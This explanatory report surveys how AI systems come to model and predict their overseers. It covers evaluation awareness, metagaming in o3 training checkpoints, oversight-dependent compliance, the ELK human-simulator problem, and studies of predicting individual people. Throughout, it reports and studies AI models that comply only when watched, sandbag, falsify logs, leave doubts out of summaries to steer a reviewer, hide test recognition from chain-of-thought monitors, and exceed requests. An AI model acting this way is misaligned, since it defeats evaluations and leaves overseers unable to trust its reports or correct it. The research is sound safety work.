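# Risks when an AI system models and predicts its human supervisors

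## What it means for an AI system to predict its overseers

An AI system's overseers are the people, and the automated processes acting for them, that judge its conduct and can retrain it, restrict it, release it to the public or shut it down. The system's model of its overseers is whatever it has learned that lets it predict their judgements, whether or not it ever puts this into words. Such a model helps the system do useful work, but the system would also need one to behave well only when it expects to be judged, or to influence what its overseers see and believe.

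### Who the overseers are and what they decide

Oversight begins in training. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text, then refine it with reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward is a number, and after each batch of attempts a program adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is whatever produces the score, in training or in testing, and can be a program, another AI model or a person.

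For a coding task, the grader may be a set of automatic checks. Where no such check exists, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use those comparisons to train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read. A system trained on these scores is already fitting its answers to a prediction of human approval.

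Testers run evaluations, which systematically assess what a system can do, how it tends to behave and what harm might follow. Safety evaluations focus on dangerous capabilities and tendencies. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes one in which the system receives a software task that nobody could complete, and the testers check whether it falsely claims success. Testers decide what to report, and often whether a system has crossed a danger threshold that its developer set in advance.

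Monitors watch a system in use and decide whether to allow an action, block it or refer it to someone more senior. They may be people, simple programs or other AI models. Many of them read the system's chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and final outputs alone. However, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of 25 expert interviews and a literature review, lists readable reasoning among the properties that future systems may lack.

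A company's managers decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

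Managers rely mostly on what other overseers report to them, so a distorted evaluation can distort a release decision made by people who did not run it. Their evidence may come as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evidence depends on properties of today's systems that may erode.

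### Four steps, with a coding agent as the example

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, must ask a human reviewer before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has worked in roughly this way, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the reviewers behave. The example below uses real figures about reviewers, but the agent's conduct is hypothetical.

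Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run single commands but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. An agent with a model of its reviewer would therefore expect far more rejections for plans than for commands. It could reach 97% accuracy on commands by always predicting approval, so a real test would be whether it can identify the 3% that users reject. The agent could make all these predictions without changing its behaviour.

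**Behaving differently where it expects judgement.** The agent now works carefully on the files that the reviewer reads and cuts corners in the rest. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures similar behaviour as an "oversight flip", the extent to which models comply under oversight but not otherwise. Reinforcement learning that did not reward scheming still raised the flip from 0.10 to 0.95 in a sales setting, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a type-checking setting, and from 0.18 to 0.43 in a test of deliberate underperformance. These figures are averages over four training runs, which varied considerably. One type-checking run ended at 0.02, and in some runs the flip shrank again with further training.

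**Selecting what the overseer sees.** The agent also writes the summary for each change. It mentions the checks that passed but omits a doubt it had noted in its chain of thought. Every sentence in the summary may still be true. The reviewer in the example approves the change based on what he believes the agent did, and most of that belief comes from the agent. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting human feedback using a model of what the evaluator believes the system did.

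**Changing the overseer's beliefs, methods or dependence.** After months of trouble-free summaries, the reviewer comes to believe the agent is reliable and stops opening the files. Eventually he may no longer be able to judge them, because each round of delegation weakens the skill he needs to oversee the next. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the same cycle with a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the judgement that comes from drafting them.

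A system steers oversight when it alters an overseer's decisions by choosing what the overseer sees, believes or depends on. Selecting information and changing the overseer are both forms of steering, and a system can predict its overseer well without doing either. Overseers can also become less careful without any influence from the system, as Anthropic's data illustrate. The company hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request on screen with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them laxer than usual, although they knew somebody was evaluating them.

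Anthropic responded with an automated check, which since August 2026 has handled most of these approvals by default for individual and team subscribers. In the company's test, it blocked 89% of the same commands. Changing the overseer's methods can therefore improve oversight, but this change also means that one AI model now checks another and the user depends on both.

### Why prediction is ordinary and often wanted

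An assistant that could not anticipate what people want would be close to useless. When asked to "clean up this folder", it has to guess which files the owner would be upset to lose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes this ability in its account of control, using a distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under what the paper calls intention-based control, it models human intentions and does what people probably meant. Literal obedience can be dangerous, so developers need some intention-based control, which requires a system that models people.

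The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that when an AI system models its overseers, their evaluations can become less reliable. Its example is an advanced AI system that designs a city's transit network. Engineers test the system on invented data, and the designs look good to them. If the system has no model of human approval, the engineers' impression is fair evidence that the designs are good. If it has such a model, the designs may partly fit the engineers' taste, and their inspection is no longer an independent audit. The essay compares this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

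Suppose half of an agent's changes are sound, and the reviewer approves 90% of the sound changes and 10% of the unsound ones. Then 90% of the approved changes are sound. If the agent gets better at producing changes that look right, and the reviewer starts approving 60% of the unsound ones, the overall approval rate rises from 50% to 75%. The agent seems to the reviewer to have improved, but the share of approved changes that are sound has fallen to 60%.

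The essay favored more research on systems that do not model people. It acknowledged that avoiding such modeling is hard, because even a puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, and that training on human text makes a system more likely to model people. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human text, so for them the open question is mostly how their model of the overseer affects their behavior.

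### The path from prediction to catastrophe

In the catastrophe considered here, overseers decide to give a dangerous system more autonomy because the evidence they see was fitted to their own expectations of what a safe system looks like. Many conditions have to hold for this to happen.

An AI system's ability to predict its overseers is dangerous only if the system has some tendency they would reject if they saw it. Its model of the overseers must also be accurate in the cases that matter, such as the evaluations that inform a release decision, and not just on average.

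The prediction must then affect what the system does or shows. Apollo Research (2026), a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worries that a model that can deceive and can recognise when it is being tested may appear benign in the evaluation and act differently in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task as presented. They point out that if a model's good behaviour depends on believing that somebody is monitoring it, the model may stop behaving well when it doesn't believe this.

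The next condition is that nothing else gives the system away. More evidence of the same kind will not necessarily help the overseer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that identical observations can fit different internal models of the world, which lead to different choices once conditions change. An overseer can sometimes still rule out particular decisions, but only under assumptions about how the system's internal model relates to the data. This condition can fail, as in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, where unwelcome evidence reached the managers and they stopped the release. That case does not show how much the tests missed.

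A further condition is that overseers relax their oversight in response to good news. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives reasons to expect this. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They objected that trust in AI grows over time while scrutiny falls, that companies may relax permissions to move faster, and that AI systems may help build the monitors that later oversee them. Claude Code usage is consistent with this, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

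Finally, the extra freedom must give the system access to something that can do great damage before anyone revokes that freedom. This may require less cunning than one would expect. The same review describes the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, and ordinary controls had let the update through. The process for revoking freedom is also less settled than the process for granting it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* notes that one named role can approve a model's temporary use before an audit ends, but the public record names no role that would withdraw that approval.

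Evidence bearing on the whole chain comes from Uuk and colleagues, who assessed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control and judged the risk "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the most advanced ones. The assessment also left out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions through trust or competitive pressure until they can no longer intervene effectively. The path described here partly depends on this passive kind too, because the overseers grant the system its autonomy.

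### Why regulated firms are a useful comparison

Regulators have long faced a version of this problem. A bank's managers know its loans better than the examiner who inspects them, and a drug company's scientists know their product better than the official who approves it. AI evaluators are in a similar position. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the UK AI Security Institute has human evaluators judge systems that may outperform them on key tasks.

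Regulators and the overseers of an AI system both have to judge a party that knows more than they do, often using material that party supplied. A firm can learn what its inspectors look for, behave better when it expects a visit, choose what goes into its filings and make the agency rely on its expertise. The firm may eventually lead the regulator to serve the industry's interests over the public's, which scholars call regulatory capture. Governments have also had time to try remedies and see how well they work.

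Firms can spend money and offer jobs to officials, and courts can fine them and send their executives to prison. An AI system has no jobs to offer and no legal liability of its own, though its developer has both. It can act much faster than a company, and it can run as many copies with the same internal settings, so one fault may appear in all of them at once. Its overseers can repeat the same test on it thousands of times and examine its internal activity, which inspectors cannot do with a board of directors.

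In this comparison, the AI system is the firm, and the developer's graders, testers, monitors and managers are the regulator. This can be confusing because AI developers are themselves firms with their own regulators.

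## How training gives a system a model of its overseers

A language model first learns about the people who will judge it from the text that people write, and later from the scores that graders give its answers, though developers rarely set out to teach it about them.

### What human text supplies

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People wrote most of it, so the model predicts better if it can work out what a writer believes, wants or dislikes. To predict a reviewer's comments on code, for example, it has to anticipate what an experienced programmer would object to. The text also includes papers, news stories and forum posts about how companies test AI systems, which *Training Natural Schemers* notes are full of descriptions of evaluation and monitoring.

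Traces of this knowledge appear inside models before any further training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six models with public weights 16 pairs of prompts each. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The researchers built a detector from the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt, then tried it on real conversations and questions from an honesty test. Given one of each, the detector told them apart more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

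Two of the six models belong to the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The detector already worked to some extent on the versions straight from pretraining. It worked significantly better once developers had trained the models on example answers, and later stages changed little. Test questions tend to look different from ordinary chat, so this does not prove that a model has a concept of being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 models in which detection mostly followed the format of the test.

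Pretraining text also influences how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, were less aligned themselves. More text that portrayed AI positively had the opposite effect, and the influence persisted through further training.

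### What approval adds

When raters score a model's answers, training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If human raters reward correct answers, the model learns to be correct, and if they also prefer answers that are confident or agree with them, it learns to give those too. Nobody has to tell the model about the raters, because each score carries a little information about them.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy) also raised their evaluation awareness, meaning their recognition of tests. This happened whether the researchers distinguished tests from real use by writing style or through the model's standing instructions.

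Training a model to please graders does not always teach it to mislead them. A well-known earlier paper reported that training on human feedback had taught language models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* repeated one of its experiments with a more realistic set-up. The model stopped exploiting the grader's weaknesses, and its accuracy rose above 70%. Training may teach a model to exploit a grader mainly when this is easier than getting the answer right.

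### Honest answers and predicted answers

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the underlying difficulty in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Suppose developers train a system to make money for its owner and also to answer questions about the world. They train it to answer using questions that people can answer reliably, hoping it learns to say what it knows. For example, if it bought a company's shares because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger.

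Christiano calls this the intended policy. But the system could also do well in training by predicting what a human would say and saying that. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy, a term he also uses more broadly for any policy that answers well only because good answers score well in training. If the system is predicting human answers, its answers become unreliable on questions that people could not have answered themselves.

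Later the same year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave a detailed version. An AI system runs the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and picks plans whose predicted pictures people would like. People can judge the pictures but cannot follow the more complicated plans. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

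The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts what the system has worked out into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. Or the reporter might become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from only the video and the plan.

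The direct translator gives the answer that follows from what the system knows, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would give based on what that person sees. People wrote the training answers based on what they saw, so a perfect human simulator makes no errors in training. The direct translator makes an error whenever its answer differs from the person's, so it can match the human simulator's score but never beat it.

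If the training set has 1,000 video clips and the labeller is always right, both reporters score 1,000. Now suppose that glare on the glass in 20 clips makes the labeller say the diamond is gone when it is still on its pedestal. The human simulator still scores 1,000 because it predicts these mistakes, but the direct translator drops to 980, so training now favours the human simulator.

After training, the diamond disappears, but the camera still shows it in place. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. The labeller, who sees only the camera image, would mark the human simulator's answer correct.

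Christiano gives a further reason to expect the instrumental policy. A system that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas answering honestly may require it to learn how to translate its knowledge into human language. A reader commented on his post that most questions have many correct answers in different words, so even an honest system needs some idea of how people think to choose the expected wording. Finding a model of the overseer inside a system would therefore not reveal which policy it follows.

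Many machine-learning researchers are more hopeful. Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he has spoken to expect sufficiently capable models to learn the intended policy. Answering as well as one can does look simpler than simulating somebody else. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which reporter training would find, even if the labeller never errs. They do not claim that it would find the human simulator, but they want a method that works in the worst case.

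The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator must give the same answer in two situations that look identical on camera, even if the diamond is safe in only one. One strategy that received an honourable mention would reward reporters for responding to the real difference. Christiano also considered hiding information about humans from the system, but in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* he judged that this was probably not a good solution.

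Equal rewards for two policies also led to the oversight flips in *Training Natural Schemers*. The researchers monitored every training session, so the model earned the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when watched. Before this training, they had given the model certain traits, including a habit of treating rules as means to an end. A comparison model without those traits showed no oversight-dependent behaviour in two of the three settings, and only some in the third. The result replicated fully in one Qwen model and partly in a larger one, but not in the Nemotron models. When two policies earn the same reward, the model's earlier training seems to have a large effect on which one it learns.

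### The metagaming study

The most detailed measurements from a commercial model's training come from the metagaming study by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They examined checkpoints (saved versions) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before OpenAI gave it any safety training.

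The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player may use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya distinguish it from alignment-evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that somebody is testing its alignment. A model that reasons about which hidden checks will run on its code is metagaming, even if it has not concluded whether it is in training, a test or real use. It may also be wrong about what the checks reward.

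They looked most closely at five test environments:

- In a survey test, the model privately answers questions that will help determine its future upgrades. It must then give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers show too much interest in power. The test is whether the copy is honest.
- In a sandbagging test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome consequence, and the testers look for deliberate underperformance.
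- In the impossible coding task, described earlier, the testers look for a false claim of success.
- In a log-falsification test, the model has to record values beyond a required limit, under pressure to change them.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, the testers look for deception aimed at a higher score.

The instructions in the last two push the model hard towards a goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya picked these five largely for technical reasons and see no principled reason to average them. They also used a wider set of alignment tests and OpenAI's internal collection of hard engineering tasks.

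The researchers had another AI model judge whether each chain of thought contained metagaming, and they added narrower measures for particular tests. They reported the share of attempts that contained such reasoning, so a passing remark can count as much as a page of speculation. As training went on, o3 increasingly used the obscure terms "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and the researchers found these terms only by reading extensively by hand.

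During this training, stated alignment-evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts at the alignment tests, although the training had included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. After the training, o3 was not significantly better at telling real interactions from tests when the researchers asked it to. The training may have made o3 more inclined to think about how somebody would judge it, without making it much better at recognising a test.

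In the log-falsification test, metagaming became steadily more common over training while the amount of reasoning per attempt stayed roughly constant, so the increase is unlikely to be just a result of later checkpoints writing more and touching on more subjects. Incentives also affected how evaluation awareness changed over training. In the standard sandbagging test, a score above a threshold blocks the model's deployment. When the researchers told the model that a score below the threshold would block it, their measures of evaluation awareness no longer rose significantly.

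Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, so an overseer who sees a lot of it cannot infer from it how the model will act. In one sandbagging transcript, the model followed a rule against using code because somebody might inspect the conversation. In the survey test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and changed little overall. A model can reach different conclusions in different settings about what will score well. It may correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that following a harmful instruction will earn the reward.

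The researchers also found no transcript in which the model took on a malicious persona, and successful cheating on its training tasks remained very rare.

A follow-up, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, reduced the conflict to a choice between two kinds of number. The instructions specified one kind, while a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggested that the other would earn reward. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3. It did not do so when the hint referred to something undesirable, such as a cost, which counts against the idea that it would follow any hint. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that a human would review its reasoning.

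### Two readings of a falling number

Safety training came next, and its effects varied by test. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

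Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the fall in measured metagaming in the log-falsification test. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave its metagaming out of the chain of thought. Their data are not enough to tell which is right. The classifier covers only written reasoning, so it misses any metagaming the model no longer writes down. Falsified logs also nearly disappeared, but this fits both explanations, because a model that had learned what graders want in this situation would stop falsifying logs too.

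Researchers have since shown that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently in tests and in real use. When they removed every detectable mention of evaluation from one model's reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3 points. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but not that this explains o3's behaviour.

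If a model says less often that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it recognises fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two successive Claude models. From the earlier model to the later one, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

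The tools for examining a model's internal activity are not yet good enough to show which interpretation is right. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answers when it recognised a test, while rarely mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from internal activity using three families of tools, and none did so reliably. The symbol did not track recognition consistently, which may have made the task harder. When the model's standing instructions identified it as one of the models that use the symbol, it added the symbol on over 99% of questions in two standard question-and-answer tests, but on only 5% of prompts in one safety test and about 15% of real conversations. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that, in ordinary models, the internal signal poorly predicted whether a model would mention a test in response to the same prompt.

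According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic unintentionally trained two of its models against their chains of thought, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks acceptable to a monitor.

Stated metagaming is rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that a monitor flagged it, and people confirmed it, in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. In a sample of public ChatGPT traffic, the figure was about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two rates are not comparable because the samples came from different models and used different units. Both rates also exclude any metagaming that the monitor missed or the models did not write down.

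### The same pattern in other models

The closest open counterpart to the o3 study is *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026). The researchers ran 444 safety-related prompts eight times at each of many checkpoints and used an AI judge to find chains of thought in which the model considered that it might be being tested. About 1% did at the end of pretraining. The rate rose substantially when developers trained the model on example answers, then fell sharply after preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

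Copying probably explains much of the early rise. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the example answers, and 21% of its answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. So did 8% of the preferred answers used in preference tuning. The later rise needs another explanation, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The researchers could not examine those attempts for a cause because the developers had not released them.

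The reinforcement-learning result agrees with the o3 study, but it covers only stated evaluation awareness on safety prompts, which is narrower than metagaming. The researchers also doubt that OLMo's training resembles that of the most advanced models.

OpenAI lists several models whose training checkpoints reason about graders without being prompted to, including Claude models and its own GPT-5.6. In July, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the o3 run and found that its checkpoints increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred.

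OpenAI's newer releases have continued in the same direction. The news site Forkast, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that metagaming appeared more often in GPT-5.6 Sol's stated reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a section on metagaming. The company still measures metagaming by having an AI model read the chain of thought, and the essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra may be leaving some of its awareness unstated. Finished models differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning than comparing checkpoints from a single run.

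An AI model's awareness that it is being tested affects how its test results can be interpreted. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that Astra's outputs expressed this awareness much more than Sol's did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

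## How accurately AI systems can predict particular people

An AI system can recognise that somebody is judging it and still predict the judgement badly. Predicting the average response of a group is easiest. Predicting one particular person's answers to familiar kinds of question is harder, and predicting that person's reaction to something new is harder still.

To steer its oversight, an AI system would usually need to predict how one person will react to something new. For example, a coding agent that leaves a doubt out of its summary gains from the omission only if the reviewer would have objected to the doubt. When developers pool ratings from many people, as they often do in training, predicting the average reaction can be enough.

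### Groups

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such experiments, researchers show people different material and measure how far it shifts their average answer. The team had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants. Its predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

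The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, adds that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results. However, GPT-4 consistently predicted shifts that were too large. It also did worse on a second archive of 15 very large studies, where it did about as well as experts' pooled predictions.

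Newer models can predict how a population's answers to a survey question will divide between the options. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and then new survey questions. On average, about 3% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. The model was less reliable at predicting how groups differ, getting the direction of the difference right about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model based on demographics.

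### One person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of individual prediction, and the researchers have since updated it with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave the model one person's material at a time and told it to answer as that person.

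The main test used questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% |
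| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same material, also trained on other participants' answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An AI system that predicts a person's answers with 60% accuracy does only slightly better than one that always guesses the most common answer. A system is also unlikely to reach 100%, because people answer differently about a fifth of the time when asked the same questions again.

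Some studies divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Opus 5.5 would score 92% on that measure, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. Given the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

A system can predict a person's judgments more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a reviewer would approve a borderline change 80% of the time. Two of her verdicts on it would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a system that always predicted approval would be right 80% of the time.

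Models can also predict people from records collected for other purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used answers that 500 people had given to a long-running German survey. The best correlation between predicted and real answers, comparing people on the same question, was 0.59. Adding more information about each person improved the predictions by less and less. The best accuracy was 78.8%, but this measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the result is not comparable with the figures in the table.

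A model can have low error without having captured the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models predicted people's personality scores, many predictions stayed close to the population average. Such predictions have low error for typical people but fail for unusual ones.

### Reactions to something new

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detailed knowledge of a person carries over to new situations. A digital twin here is a language model that has one real person's answers to over 500 questions in its prompt. An earlier test found that these twins' accuracy was 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, but it didn't compare the twins with predictions from demographics. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness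 to share an article or apply for a job.

The AI twins scored 0.748 at predicting their human counterparts' answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between the twins' answers and their counterparts' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variation between people.

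Models have improved since then. On the General Social Survey, the answers that Opus 5.5 predicted with full information were closer to the real person's answers than to a generic simulation's. However, in the games that Park and colleagues ran for real money, no version of Opus 5.5 predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did, and adding interviews and surveys did not help.

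*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's responses. The data came from a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants.

A record of what someone has just done in the same situation seems more useful for predicting their next choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of the same name on over 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The model predicts a person's next choice from the instructions, what the person has seen and their earlier choices in that session. For people outside its training data, it gave the choices they made an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64%, compared with about 57% for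 specialised psychological models.

Critics suspected that Centaur was mostly continuing patterns in each person's past choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained similar models and then masked the content of what participants had seen and been told. Masking removed about 76% of the models' gains from training, so past choices alone could not explain their success. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best model without this training. Centaur has done better on new tasks, so it is unclear how far the skill transfers to them.

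Planning several exchanges ahead with a reviewer would be even harder, because the system would have to build on its own predictions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur this way and found that it struggled to reproduce human-like behaviour, even on tasks it was trained on.

The test closest to steering people uses a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change their mind. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, scored 65% without information about the poster and 68% with a profile drawn from the poster's past posts. The profile slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's score. Both models predicted mostly from the post and the comment, and the profile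 helped little or not at all.

### Judges, peer reviewers and code reviewers

Overseers resemble expert reviewers more than survey respondents, because they judge submitted work against standards. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten current models on 110 US Supreme Court cases. They withheld the justices' names but supplied profiles of their legal views, which the models had built from earlier opinions. For each case, the models predicted the positions of the justices who wrote the majority opinion and the dissent. Without a profile, a model gives the same answer for both justices, so it scores exactly 50%.

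With profiles, the models averaged 62% accuracy, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. Without profiles, their answers matched the court's actual decision in 91% of cases, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to the models recalling the decisions. This recall seems to have made it harder for them to predict individual justices. Even with a profile, the models were right about the dissenting justice only 41% of the time on average.

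A judge may be easier to predict from colleagues' decisions than from a profile. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier statistical method that predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from past votes and the other eight justices' votes in the same case, without using the content of the case.

AI systems look more accurate in peer review. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI scores with human ones for 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores matched the average of a paper's reviewers more closely than another human reviewer's did (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match), but two other models did worse than the human reviewer.

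That comparison favours a model that gives scores near the middle. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 4, 6 and 8. Comparing each reviewer with the average of the other two gives errors of 3, 0 and 3. Against the same averages, a model that gave the paper 6 would have errors of 1, 0 and 1, without predicting anything about the reviewer who gave it 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less impressive at predicting decisions, ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time.

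Results also vary a lot between models and settings. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while another model's scores had no correlation with it. For grant proposals, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.22 between models and reviewers, and 0.34 between the models themselves. An AI grader may therefore be easier for an AI system to predict than a human grader. Low correlations with human reviewers are partly due to the reviewers often disagreeing with each other.

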